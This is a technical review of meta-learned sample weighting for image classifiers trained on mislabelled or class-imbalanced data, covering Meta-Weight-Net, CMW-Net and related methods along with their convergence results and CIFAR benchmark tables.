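L2RW computes every weight from scratch, so an image's weight depends on which other images are in its batch. Shu and colleagues (2019) tracked the weights of ten mislabelled CIFAR-10 images during training with 40% uniform noise, and found that the L2RW weights fluctuated from epoch to epoch. With their own method, Meta-Weight-Net, the weights fluctuated less and settled.

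Meta-Weight-Net adds a second, tiny network that turns an image's loss into its weight. It has one hidden layer of 100 units, and its output always lies between 0 and 1. That makes about 300 adjustable numbers in place of one weight per image, and it is still enough to approximate almost any continuous curve. With φ for the parameters of this network and V(loss; φ) for the weight it produces, each training step makes three updates:

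1. trial update of the classifier: θ̂(φ) = θ − (α/n) × Σ V(lossᵢ; φ) gᵢ
2. update of the weighting network: φ_new = φ − β × (gradient with respect to φ of the trusted loss at θ̂(φ))
3. real update of the classifier: θ_new = θ − (α/n) × Σ V(lossᵢ; φ_new) gᵢ

The second update contains the same dot products as L2RW. Working out the gradient gives

φ_new = φ + (αβ/n) × Σ sᵢ × ∂V(lossᵢ; φ)/∂φ

where sᵢ is the dot product of image *i*'s gradient with the average trusted gradient. An image whose gradient agrees with the trusted one pushes the curve up at its own loss, and an image whose gradient disagrees pushes it down.

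The weighting curves that Shu and colleagues obtained match the hand-made rules. With an imbalance factor of 100, the weight rose with the loss, as in the focal loss. With 40% uniform noise, the weight fell as the loss rose, as in self-paced learning. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs labelled from sellers' descriptions, the weight rose at small losses and fell at large ones. Shu and colleagues interpret this last curve as giving more weight to difficult but correctly labelled pictures and less to pictures with wrong labels.

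### Why one curve cannot serve both faults

A learned curve still sets weights from the loss alone, so images with equal losses get equal weights. Suppose the second and third images in the worked example have equal losses. Their dot products are −0.5 and 0.2, so together they lower the curve at that loss by 0.3, and the third image loses weight even though it would help the classifier. Where mislabelled images and correct images of rare classes have similar losses, the weights of both groups rise or fall depending on which group's dot products have the larger total magnitude.

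A single weighting curve can also fail when label noise is the only problem. Shu and colleagues (2022) trained Meta-Weight-Net with 40% asymmetric noise, where correctly and incorrectly labelled examples have similar losses. The learned curve gave higher weights to examples with higher losses, the opposite of what it did under uniform noise.

The remedy, CMW-Net (class-aware Meta-Weight-Net), uses several weighting curves. A separate curve for each class would take a lot of computation and have few images to learn from, so CMW-Net sorts the classes into three groups by size. It does this with K-means clustering, which finds three typical sizes and assigns each class to the nearest. The weighting network has one output for each group, and an image's weight comes from the output for its labelled class's group. All three curves share the hidden layer, which reduces overfitting.

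Class size is a useful clue when it correlates with the type of problem in the data, as when asymmetric noise shrinks the clean classes and enlarges the ones that receive wrong labels. In experiments with such noise, CMW-Net learned to give images with larger losses more weight in small and middle-sized classes and less weight in large ones. With imbalance alone, it gave tail classes higher weights. With uniform noise, its weighting curves for the three class sizes were nearly the same.

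The class-size clue fails if the noise leaves class sizes unchanged, for example when 40% of the images in each class are relabelled as the next class in a cycle. CMW-Net also cannot tell the genuine truck from the cat labelled "truck". Both have the same loss and labelled class, so they get the same weight.

### Trusted images from the training set, and soft labels

CMW-Net's trusted set consists of low-loss training images, which are easy to classify and probably resemble one another. To add variety, Shu and colleagues (2022) apply mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels in random proportions. For example, a blend of 70% of a cat image and 30% of a dog image is labelled "70% cat, 30% dog".

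A low weight also wastes whatever a mislabelled picture could teach. The extended version, CMW-Net-SL, therefore uses the weight *v* to divide an image's influence between its given label and a guess derived from the network's earlier predictions:

loss = v × (loss under the given label) + (1 − v) × (loss under the guess)

The weight *v* rises if the gradient under the given label has a larger dot product with the trusted gradient than the gradient under the guess does. Because *v* and 1 − *v* add up to 1, this version cannot give images of rare classes extra influence. If the label and the guess are both wrong, the image still counts in full, a weakness Fan and Li also found in DivideMix's blend.

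### A separate weight for each class score

A single weight per image discards correct information along with the wrong. The cat labelled "truck" pushes the cat score down, the dog score down and the truck score up, and the push on the dog score is right. In *Generalized Data Weighting via Class-level Gradient Manipulation*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) give each of these pushes its own weight:

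push on score *j* = ω_j × (p_j − y_j)

In ordinary cross-entropy, the pushes on all the scores add up to zero. Chen and colleagues keep this property, which fixes the weight of the labelled class once the others are set:

ω_label = Σ ω_j p_j / (1 − p_label), with the sum over the other classes

Their method chooses the weights in two stages. The first copies Meta-Weight-Net's weight to every class for the trial update. Computing the gradient of the trusted loss with respect to φ then also produces the derivative for each class weight. The second stage reuses these derivatives, so it needs no further passes through the network. It moves each class weight by at most 0.2 in the direction that lowers the trusted loss.

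Suppose the weighting network gives the mislabelled cat a weight of 0.1. The second stage then lowers the weight for "cat" to −0.1 and raises the weight for "dog" to 0.3, which makes the weight for "truck" 0.008.

| Weights | Push on cat | Push on dog | Push on truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.665 | 0.245 | −0.910 |
| 0.1 for the whole image | 0.067 | 0.024 | −0.091 |
| One weight per class | −0.067 | 0.073 | −0.007 |

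A negative push raises a score. After the adjustment, training on the picture raises the cat score, lowers the dog score and barely affects the truck score, so the network learns something true from it despite its label. The adjustments come from the image's own gradient, so they can also distinguish the mislabelled cat from a genuine truck even when both have the same loss. The limit of 0.2 keeps the adjustments small.

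### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Ren and colleagues proved that L2RW never increases the trusted loss. They assume that:

- the gradient of the trusted loss changes at a limited rate, at most *L*;
- no training image's gradient is longer than σ;
- the step size is at most 2n/(Lσ²), where *n* is the batch size;
- every step uses the whole trusted set.

Under these conditions, the smallest squared gradient of the trusted loss in the first *T* steps is at most *C*/√*T* for some constant *C*, so halving this limit takes four times as many steps. Shu and colleagues prove the same rate for the weighting network in both of their papers, and they also show that the gradient of the weighted training loss approaches zero.

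The trusted loss can still be high at a critical point. *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a run of Meta-Weight-Net on CIFAR-10 with more than 50% flip noise in which the training loss fell quickly but the trusted loss stayed high.

A low trusted loss does not guarantee that a network has avoided learning wrong labels either. A network that has memorised every training label, right or wrong, and also fits the trusted images has a trusted gradient of almost zero, so it satisfies the theorems. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to such convergence results.

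The 2019 theorem also restricts the classifier's step size to *k*/*T*, where *k* is a constant and *T* is the number of training steps. The step sizes add up to *k* and the gradients are bounded, so the classifier can move only a limited distance however long it trains. The theorem is therefore of little use for understanding a network that trains long enough to memorise its labels. The 2022 version removes this limit by letting the steps shrink only as 1/√*T*. Sun and colleagues use *k*/*T*, as in the 2019 theorem, for their own method.

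### How long the filtering lasts

Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to the weights themselves. They analysed a very wide fully connected network trained with squared error on two classes. Each image has its own weight between 0 and 1, which moves a little at every step according to its effect on the trusted loss. The main assumption is that two images have a positive gradient similarity at the start of training if they belong to the same class and a negative one if they do not. The push on an image's weight is then approximately

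(error on the image) × Σ (similarity to a trusted image × error on that trusted image)

with the sum over the trusted images. The theorem describes three phases.

1. In the alignment phase all the errors are large, and the weights of correctly labelled images rise to 1 while those of mislabelled images fall to 0.
2. In the filtering phase the weights of mislabelled images stay at 0 while the errors on the trusted set shrink.
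3. In the post-filtering phase the trusted errors are so small that the push almost vanishes. Small approximation errors then outweigh it, and nothing guarantees that mislabelled images keep a weight of zero.

The theorems of Zhai and colleagues do not apply to the zero weights of the second phase, but the protection these weights give weakens once the network fits the trusted images. In a two-class experiment on MNIST, the weights of mislabelled images drifted slightly above zero late in training.

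Zhang and colleagues also designed a replacement that does not depend on the trusted errors and needs no trial update. It compares the features of each training image with those of the trusted images, after subtracting the trusted set's average features. Suppose the average similarities of a picture labelled "truck" are 0.6 to the trusted cats, 0.2 to the dogs and 0.1 to the trucks. The method takes these steps:

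1. Subtract the second-highest average, 0.2, which leaves 0.4, 0 and −0.1.
2. Multiply the result for the labelled class by 1 and the others by −1/(C − 1), where *C* is the number of classes. Here that factor is −½, so the results become −0.2, 0 and −0.1.
3. Add them up, which gives −0.3, and lower the picture's weight accordingly.

For a genuine truck with similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the total is +0.45 and the weight rises. The update formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would raise the mislabelled picture's weight. The weights cannot exceed 1, and the rule does not use class sizes, so it helps with wrong labels but not with rare classes.

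### The cost, and ways to reduce it

Each L2RW update needs a forward and a backward pass on the training batch, the same on the trusted batch, a backward pass through the first backward pass, and a final backward pass for the real update. Ren and colleagues estimate that this takes about three times as long as plain training. L2RW also uses more memory, because it has to store the whole trial update to differentiate through it.

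The dot product used to compute the weights is a sum over layers, so leaving some layers out reduces computation. *Faster Meta Update Strategy for Noise-Robust Deep Learning* (2021) trains a sampler to include or skip each layer's contribution.

A trained weighting network can also be reused on a new dataset. Shu and colleagues (2022) trained CMW-Net on CIFAR-10 and applied it to WebVision, a much larger collection of web images. The user groups the new classes by size and takes each weight from the curves learned on CIFAR-10, so training on the new dataset needs no trial updates or trusted images. This assumes that loss, class size and label quality are related in a similar way in both datasets.

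*Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) avoids differentiating through an update. It starts from meta label correction (MLC), in which a second network proposes a corrected label from an image's features and given label. The method takes one ordinary training step on the corrected labels and measures how far the loss drops. It then updates both networks using the gradient of the trusted loss plus a multiple of the gradient of that drop. The multiple grows when the two gradients conflict, so that progress on the trusted set does not undo what the classifier has learned from the large training set.

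A first version, which took five inner steps, was no faster than MLC. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, its classifier overfitted the trusted images, so its trusted loss was low but its test accuracy was 67.56%, compared with 86.08% for MLC. The final version, EBOMLC, takes one inner step and measures the trusted loss on a blend of 20% classifier output and 80% label-network output. The trusted images therefore train both networks, and the classifier is less likely to overfit them. Nguyen and Ta also relax the rule for the multiple when the trusted and training images pull the label network in opposite directions.

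They measured training times for a ResNet-32 on the same type of graphics processor, with EBOMLC as the unit:

| Method | Relative training time |
|---|---|
| GLC | 0.33 |
| EBOMLC | 1.00 |
| L2RW | 1.69 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 1.89 |
| MLC | 2.28 |

GLC, which uses its trusted set once to estimate the transition matrix, is still three times as fast as the fastest two-level method. The convergence theorems for EBOMLC cover only the classifier. Nguyen and Ta chose not to guarantee convergence for the label network because they expect that converging on very noisy data would make its corrections worse.

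### Rescaling the scores at random

Sun and colleagues (March 2026) replace the weight with a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each class score. A second network computes the multipliers from the image's features and given label, so a cat and a truck that are both labelled "truck" can get different multipliers even if their losses are equal. If the mislabelled cat's multipliers are all 0.1, its scores shrink from 2, 1 and 0 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and its push on the truck score falls from 0.91 to 0.07. After training, the classifier works without the second network.

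The multipliers are random. The second network outputs an average and a spread for each one, and training draws a value from that range. Without a constraint, such a network tends to shrink the spread to zero, which removes the regularising effect of the randomness. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues add a third network, which predicts the multipliers from the features alone, and a small penalty on the difference between the two networks' predictions. The penalty also discourages the second network from relying on the label when it conflicts with the features.

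With 70% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, the spread sometimes collapsed to zero without the penalty but remained stable with it. The penalty also saves time. A version without it that averaged five draws took 7.04 minutes per epoch, while the full method took 2.20 minutes with one draw and was slightly more accurate. The full method still differentiates through a trial update, as Meta-Weight-Net does. If no trusted images are available, Sun and colleagues train the classifier normally for a few epochs and then use the 1,000 training images with the lowest losses, choosing them again every epoch.

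## CIFAR experiments with one fault at a time

Wrong labels and rare classes call for opposite weighting rules, but these don't conflict when a training set has only one of the two faults. A method that weights images in the right direction then beats plain training, and one that weights them the wrong way usually does worse. These experiments can therefore measure how much accuracy a method recovers from one known fault. They can't show whether it would tell a mislabelled cat from a correctly labelled truck in a rare class, because no training set has both faults. They also favour fixed rules, since the experimenter knows the fault and can pick the rule that suits it.

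### Wrong labels, with trusted images to learn from

Shu and colleagues (2019) compared Meta-Weight-Net with plain training and ten other methods, averaging results over five runs. The trusted set had 1,000 images. The tables show the methods that learn from trusted images. "Fine-tuning" means training normally and then continuing on the trusted images alone. All figures are test accuracies in per cent.

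| Uniform noise, WRN-28-10 | Plain | Fine-tuning | L2RW | GLC | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0% | 95.60 | 95.65 | 92.38 | 94.30 | 94.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 68.07 | 80.47 | 86.92 | 88.28 | 89.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 53.12 | 78.75 | 82.24 | 83.49 | 84.07 |
| CIFAR-100, 0% | 79.95 | 80.88 | 72.99 | 73.75 | 78.76 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 51.11 | 52.49 | 60.79 | 61.31 | 67.73 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 30.92 | 38.16 | 48.15 | 50.81 | 58.75 |

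Plain training loses 27 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a stated label-noise rate of 40%, and Meta-Weight-Net recovers 21 of them. Its lead over GLC, which estimates the transition matrix from the trusted images, is at most one point on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it is 6.4 points at 40% noise and 7.9 at 60%. One likely reason is that GLC must estimate each row of 100 probabilities on CIFAR-100 from only ten trusted images, whereas Meta-Weight-Net learns a single curve from all 1,000. The paper describes the CIFAR-100 lead at 60% as a gain of "more than 15%", which is a relative figure (58.75 is 15.6% more than 50.81).

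Part of these gains comes from having the trusted images, regardless of how a method uses them. On CIFAR-10 with 60% of labels corrupted, fine-tuning on those images gains 25.6 points over plain training and Meta-Weight-Net gains 31.0. On CIFAR-100 at the same rate, the gains are 7.2 and 27.8 points, so the weighting accounts for most of Meta-Weight-Net's gain there.

The rows without noise show how much accuracy each defence loses when the data has no faults, which matters to anyone who does not know whether their labels are wrong. L2RW loses 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.0 on CIFAR-100, probably because it gives zero weight to any image whose gradient opposes that of the trusted batch, even if the label is correct. GLC loses 1.3 and 6.2 points, and Meta-Weight-Net loses about one point on each set.

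Rules with a fixed form were less dependable. Self-paced learning, which drops images above a loss threshold, reached 86.41% on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise but 53.10% at 60%, the same as plain training. On CIFAR-100 at 60% noise it scored 19.08%, nearly 12 points below plain training. With uncorrupted CIFAR-100 labels, self-paced learning scored 59.79% and Co-teaching 61.80%, 18 to 20 points below plain training. Both methods discard high-loss images, and with 100 classes many of those are correctly labelled but hard to classify.

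| Flip noise, ResNet-32 | Plain | Fine-tuning | L2RW | GLC | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0% | 92.89 | 93.23 | 89.25 | 91.02 | 92.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 76.83 | 82.47 | 87.86 | 89.68 | 90.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 70.77 | 74.07 | 85.66 | 88.92 | 87.54 |
| CIFAR-100, 0% | 70.50 | 70.72 | 64.11 | 65.42 | 70.11 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 50.86 | 56.98 | 57.47 | 63.07 | 64.22 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 43.01 | 46.37 | 50.98 | 62.22 | 58.64 |

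When labels are flipped to two other classes, Meta-Weight-Net leads at 20% noise, but GLC leads at 40%, by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on CIFAR-100. GLC's transition matrix can describe this noise exactly. If 20% of the cats are labelled "dog" and 20% "truck", GLC can learn both rates and correct for them, while Meta-Weight-Net, which maps each image's loss to a weight, can only give less weight to images whose loss suggests a wrong label.

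The result does not depend on the design of the weighting network. Shu and colleagues tried six shapes, from one hidden layer of 50 units to three hidden layers of 10 units each. On both image sets, every shape did better than GLC at 40% uniform noise and worse at 40% flip noise.

The focal loss gives more weight to images with a high loss, so wrong labels should make it worse than plain training. At 40% flip noise it instead scored 80.45% on CIFAR-10 and 54.13% on CIFAR-100, about 10 and 11 points above plain training, and the gap is far larger than the variation between runs. It may help because it reduces an image's influence on training as soon as the network fits the label moderately well, which leaves the network less confident in wrong labels. At 60% uniform noise the advantage disappeared, so knowing whether a rule favours high-loss or low-loss images is evidently not enough to predict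 how it will behave in a real network.

### Higher noise rates, without trusted images

CMW-Net draws its trusted set from the training images with the lowest loss. Shu and colleagues (2022) tested it on a PreAct ResNet-18 at stated noise rates of 20% to 80%, averaging results over the last ten epochs of three runs. They used both uniform noise and label flips to similar classes. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies. CMW-Net-SL is the version that replaces suspect labels with the network's predictions.

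| Method | Uniform 40% | Uniform 80% | Flips 40% | Flips 60% | Flips 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 77.52 | 53.82 | 77.85 | 69.69 | 55.20 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 87.31 | 57.36 | 87.75 | 67.21 | 57.46 |
| Forward correction | 83.25 | 54.64 | 89.87 | 87.24 | 81.07 |
| L2RW | 87.18 | 58.59 | 89.76 | 88.22 | 85.17 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 86.53 | 64.41 | 90.17 | 68.55 | 58.29 |
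| CMW-Net | 86.91 | 64.80 | 92.70 | 91.28 | 87.50 |
| DivideMix | 95.00 | 92.90 | 91.80 | 80.14 | 59.23 |
| CMW-Net-SL | 95.29 | 92.10 | 94.51 | 94.18 | 93.07 |

Under uniform noise, the main gap in accuracy is between methods that only reweight images and methods that also give them new labels. On CIFAR-10 at a stated noise rate of 80%, 72% of the labels are wrong, because replacements are drawn from all ten classes and some match the original label. A perfect weighting method would train on the 14,000 correctly labelled images and ignore the other 36,000. DivideMix and CMW-Net-SL also train on those 36,000, with labels guessed by the network, and score about 28 points higher than the best method that only weights. On CIFAR-100 at 80%, CMW-Net, which only weights, reaches 28.36%, while CMW-Net-SL reaches 55.21% and DivideMix 59.60%.

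At 80% label noise, DivideMix leads CMW-Net-SL by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 points on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 lead could be chance, because it is less than two standard errors given three runs and standard deviations of 0.31 and 0.76. The CIFAR-100 lead is too large to be chance.

At a stated noise rate of 90%, CMW-Net-SL's accuracy fell to 48.0% on CIFAR-10 and 21.2% on CIFAR-100. Shu and colleagues then added two general techniques, self-supervised pre-training, in which the network first learns from the images without labels, and training the network to give the same answer for altered copies of an image. The extended method, CMW-Net-SL+, reached 93.7% and 64.6%. The weighting scheme was the same, so the recovery at this noise rate came almost entirely from learning that does not depend on the given labels.

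### Why flips at 80% can be undone

A network can still reach 93.07% at a flip rate of 80% because the mislabelled images end up in the large classes, while the small classes have clean labels. This is true of Shu and colleagues' sets and of the earlier example of birds relabelled as airplanes. At a rate of 80%, the "bird" class in that example has 1,000 images, all of them birds, and the "airplane" class has 9,000, of which 4,000 are birds.

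A network that learns these proportions gives a bird a probability of 0.2 for "bird" and 0.8 for "airplane", so it answers "airplane". The losses are then misleading:

| Image and given label | Number | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane labelled "airplane" | 5,000 | about 0 |
| Bird labelled "airplane" | 4,000 | 0.22 |
| Bird labelled "bird" | 1,000 | 1.61 |

Any rule that treats low-loss images as correctly labelled keeps the mislabelled birds and rejects the correctly labelled ones. This is consistent with the collapse of DivideMix and generalised cross-entropy. Shu and colleagues similarly attribute DivideMix's fall to its use of one loss threshold for every class, since images in small clean classes can have a higher loss than mislabelled images in large ones.

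The correct classes can still be recovered from the labels, because every image labelled "bird" is a bird. The ten images with the lowest loss in each class are real birds and real airplanes, so CMW-Net's trusted set is correctly labelled. For the network to classify birds correctly, each of the 1,000 correctly labelled birds needs more than four times the weight of each of the 4,000 labelled "airplane". CMW-Net can assign such weights because it uses separate weighting curves for small and large classes.

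A single weighting curve has trouble even if it starts by favouring high losses. Once the network begins to classify birds correctly, the wrongly labelled images have the higher losses, so the same curve favours them. L2RW instead compares each image's gradient with that of the trusted images, so it can keep the correctly labelled birds at any loss. It reached 85.17%.

Recovery would fail if two classes had swapped 80% of their labels. Most images labelled "cat" would be dogs, including those with the lowest loss, and nothing in the training set would reveal the swap. A score of 93.07% therefore implies that labels were flipped mainly in one direction. Plain training's score of 55.20% also fits flipping labels in only about half the classes.

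On CIFAR-100, CMW-Net-SL scored 61.54% with 60% of labels flipped but only 18.34% with 80% flipped, where no other method did better. These scores are consistent with flips being spread evenly over the other four classes in each of CIFAR-100's groups of five similar classes. At 60%, the right label would keep 40% of a class's images and each wrong label would get 15%. At 80%, each of the five labels would get 20%, so a network that always found the right group could only guess within it and would score 20%. Such flips leave the class sizes unchanged, which would also explain why CMW-Net beat Meta-Weight-Net by only about one point on CIFAR-100, compared with 29 points on CIFAR-10 at 80%.

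### Errors that depend on the picture

Feature-dependent noise, which puts most wrong labels near class boundaries, is harder to repair. Shu and colleagues (2022) tested their three formulas for it on a ResNet-34.

| Feature-dependent noise | Plain | Meta-Weight-Net | CMW-Net | CMW-Net-SL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 35% | 76.7 to 78.1 | 81.3 to 82.2 | 81.5 to 82.3 | 83.1 to 84.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 70% | 42.0 to 45.6 | 38.9 to 42.4 | 42.2 to 46.3 | 44.2 to 48.3 |
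| CIFAR-100, 35% | 56.1 to 57.8 | 62.1 to 63.8 | 62.4 to 64.1 | 64.0 to 64.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 70% | 39.3 to 40.0 | 44.6 to 45.2 | 46.7 to 50.0 | 47.6 to 52.0 |

The ranges cover the three formulas. At 35%, every method beats plain training, but the gains on CIFAR-10 are four to seven points, compared with twenty under uniform noise. At 70% on CIFAR-10, Meta-Weight-Net is worse than plain training under all three formulas, and CMW-Net-SL is better by only two to three points. Most labels are wrong at that rate, and each wrong label is the class the network was already most likely to confuse with the right one. The methods can repair more of the damage on CIFAR-100, perhaps because the second most likely class varies more from picture to picture.

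In the same comparison, LRT, a method that corrects labels, scores 81.08% on CIFAR-10 with 70% noise under one formula, while every other method scores between 40% and 49%. LRT's score is also higher than its own 80.74% at 35% noise. Under another formula, its mean and standard deviation are identical to those of plain training, to the last digit. Both entries look like copying errors, so LRT's apparent win is not good evidence that it outperforms the other methods.

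When Shu and colleagues added another 30% of uniform noise or similar-class flips to the 35% level, Meta-Weight-Net's gain on CIFAR-10 shrank to 0.5 to 2.3 points. CMW-Net-SL gained 5 to 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 16 on CIFAR-100. PLC, which repeatedly corrects the labels of images on which the network is confident, was close behind except in one of the twelve settings, where it was slightly ahead.

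A related test uses open-set noise, in which some training images belong to none of the classes. Shu and colleagues replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images with images from CIFAR-100, leaving the labels unchanged. L2RW, Meta-Weight-Net and CMW-Net scored between 83.60% and 84.81%, against 84.17% for plain training, even though no label could be right for the replaced images and dropping them should be the ideal remedy. DivideMix reached 90.16% and CMW-Net-SL 92.12%, so here too the gain came with guessed labels.

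### The best recent results on wrong labels

The strongest results of 2025 and 2026 come from methods that correct labels. Fan and Li collected published scores for many of them in their paper on TRACE, the add-on that evaluates the given label and the network's prediction separately. The table also includes CMW-Net-SL+ (2022). ANNE (2025) selects probably correct labels using neighbouring images. NegScale (2026) is another method by Fan and Li. Pair noise is another name for the one-class flip.

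| Setting | DivideMix | CMW-Net-SL+ | ANNE | NegScale | ANNE with TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform 20% | 95.7 | 96.6 | 96.9 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform 50% | 94.4 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform 80% | 92.9 | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-10, pair 40% | 92.1 | – | 95.7 | 96.3 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform 20% | 76.9 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
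| CIFAR-100, uniform 50% | 74.2 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 78.7 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform 80% | 59.6 | 71.1 | 73.0 | 70.8 | 74.2 |
| CIFAR-100, pair 40% | 52.3 | – | 66.4 | 77.8 | 67.2 |

ANNE with TRACE has the best or joint best score in every uniform-noise setting. On CIFAR-100 with pair noise, RoLR, an older label-correction method, scores highest, reaching 78.1% with TRACE. Averaged over ten settings, TRACE adds 1.16 points to RoLR and 0.70 to ANNE.

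The best CIFAR-10 scores under uniform noise have risen by less than one point in the four years since CMW-Net-SL+, so this benchmark leaves little room for further improvement. Even at 80% noise, the best methods match the 95.60% that Shu and colleagues (2019) got from plain training on intact labels, and at 20% they exceed it. They do so by combining several networks, heavy image augmentation and training without labels, which would also help on clean data. A score of 97.4% therefore reflects both resistance to wrong labels and stronger training in general.

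On CIFAR-100, the methods' scores still differ by more than 20 points when label flips are concentrated. The kind of flip matters as much as the rate. DivideMix scored 52.3% with 40% pair noise, but 73.47% with Shu and colleagues' similar-class flips at the same stated rate. The CIFAR-100 scores suggest that Shu and colleagues spread the wrong labels over several classes, which would make each wrong label rarer and easier to reject.

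Sun and colleagues also report that semi-supervised methods, which treat images with suspect labels as unlabelled and let the network label them, give the best results on images. They add that these methods can do worse than methods built on a transition matrix when the image causes the label, as when a person looks at a photograph and names it. They also cite a 2023 study in which ordinary regularisation, such as averaging a network's parameters over time and augmenting the images, outperformed the leading specialised methods.

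This work still uses sample weights, but as one component among several. *CA2C* (Sheng, 2025) trains two networks in different ways, uses each to help generate labels for the other, and weights images by confidence to limit the damage from wrong generated labels.

### Rare classes alone

Reweighting brings smaller gains when the labels are correct but the classes are imbalanced. Shu and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-32 on long-tailed versions of both CIFAR datasets, with ten trusted images per class for the methods that need them. The table's columns give the imbalance factor.

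| Method | CIFAR-10, 200 | CIFAR-10, 100 | CIFAR-10, 10 | CIFAR-100, 200 | CIFAR-100, 100 | CIFAR-100, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 65.68 | 70.36 | 86.39 | 34.84 | 38.32 | 55.71 |
| Focal loss | 65.29 | 70.38 | 86.66 | 35.62 | 38.41 | 55.78 |
| Class-balanced weights | 68.89 | 74.57 | 87.49 | 36.23 | 39.60 | 57.99 |
| Fine-tuning | 66.08 | 71.33 | 86.42 | 38.22 | 41.83 | 57.44 |
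| L2RW | 66.51 | 74.16 | 85.19 | 33.38 | 40.23 | 53.73 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 68.91 | 75.21 | 87.84 | 37.91 | 42.09 | 58.46 |

On CIFAR-10 at an imbalance factor of 200, Meta-Weight-Net's learned weights and the fixed class-balanced weights of Cui and colleagues score almost the same, at 68.91% and 68.89%. Meta-Weight-Net leads by at most 0.8 points at any factor on CIFAR-10, and the comparison includes no estimate of the variation between runs. Six shapes of the weighting network gave scores from 73.50% to 75.21% at a factor of 100, and the highest is the one in the table. A user who knows that the classes are uneven can therefore get nearly the same result from a formula based on class sizes, without trusted images and in a fraction of the training time.

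On CIFAR-100, Meta-Weight-Net beats class-balanced weights by 0.5 to 2.5 points, but fine-tuning on the trusted images does about as well. Fine-tuning is slightly ahead of Meta-Weight-Net at an imbalance factor of 200, where the rarest class has more trusted images than training images, and 0.3 points behind at a factor of 100. Much of Meta-Weight-Net's advantage over class-balanced weights may therefore come from the extra images of rare classes. Fine-tuning adds little on CIFAR-10, where the rarest class has at least 25 training images.

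L2RW falls below plain training at an imbalance factor of 10 on both datasets, and also at 200 on CIFAR-100. It lost 3 to 7 points on undamaged data, and correcting a mild imbalance evidently gains too little to offset that loss.

Reweighting can't help a rare class as much as it helps with wrong labels. When some labels are wrong, many correct ones remain, and giving the wrong ones less weight lets the network learn mainly from the correct ones. Reweighting a class that has only 50 photographs adds no new photographs to it. Plain training on the full, balanced CIFAR-10 reaches 92.89% accuracy. At an imbalance factor of 100, Meta-Weight-Net closes less than a quarter of the gap between that figure and plain training on the imbalanced data.

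### Class-aware weights and several experts

Shu and colleagues (2022) repeated the imbalance tests with more recent methods. The table converts their test errors to accuracies.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 200 | CIFAR-10, 100 | CIFAR-10, 10 | CIFAR-100, 200 | CIFAR-100, 100 | CIFAR-100, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 65.68 | 70.36 | 86.39 | 34.84 | 38.32 | 55.71 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 67.20 | 73.57 | 87.55 | 36.62 | 41.61 | 58.91 |
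| CMW-Net | 72.20 | 78.85 | 89.03 | 39.15 | 44.75 | 60.59 |
| CMW-Net with LDAM | 74.43 | 80.05 | 88.58 | 40.19 | 44.13 | 59.68 |
| SADE | 80.63 | 83.22 | 90.12 | 45.22 | 49.80 | 63.60 |
| SADE with CMW-Net | 80.89 | 83.96 | 90.61 | 45.41 | 50.50 | 65.22 |

With separate weighting curves for small, medium and large classes, CMW-Net scores 1.5 to 5.3 points higher than Meta-Weight-Net, although it takes its trusted images from the training set. On CIFAR-10 at an imbalance factor of 200, most of the improvement came from the tail classes, and the head classes kept their accuracy. Part of the gain over plain training may come from longer training. CMW-Net trained for 200 epochs, but it is compared with twelve plain-training scores, one for each of six imbalance factors on both datasets, and eleven of these are identical to those of 2019, when training lasted 100 epochs.

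Adding the LDAM loss, which demands larger margins for rare classes, improves CMW-Net's accuracy at the highest imbalance factors on both datasets but slightly lowers it at a factor of 10. With LDAM, MCW, which learns one weight per class, nearly matches CMW-Net on CIFAR-10 at a factor of 100 (80.00% against 80.05%). When imbalance is the only fault, weighting each class seems to give most of the benefit of weighting each image.

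SADE improves on plain training far more than any of these do. It trains several classifiers, called experts, with different losses and uses self-supervision to decide how to combine them. At an imbalance factor of 200, it beats plain training by 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 points on CIFAR-100. On balanced data, where combining several predictions often helps too, SADE scored 92.28% on CIFAR-10 against 92.47% for plain training, and gained only 1.4 points on CIFAR-100. Its advantage on long-tailed data must therefore come mostly from how the experts divide the classes.

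CMW-Net weights add at most 0.3 points to SADE at an imbalance factor of 200, and between 0.1 and 1.6 points at milder factors from 10 to 100. These gains are small compared with what the same weights add to plain training.

Recent weighting methods still trail the older approach of training several experts. On CIFAR-100 at an imbalance factor of 100, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached 47.9% accuracy, 6.3 points above plain training, whereas SADE reached 49.80% in the 2022 comparison, a gain of 11.5 points.

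## CIFAR experiments with both faults at once

Wrong labels do more harm to rare classes than to common ones. The earlier example used CIFAR-10 with an imbalance factor of 100 and 40% uniform noise, with new labels drawn from all ten classes. The smallest class then has 32 correctly labelled images and 494 wrongly labelled ones, 200 of which come from the largest class alone.

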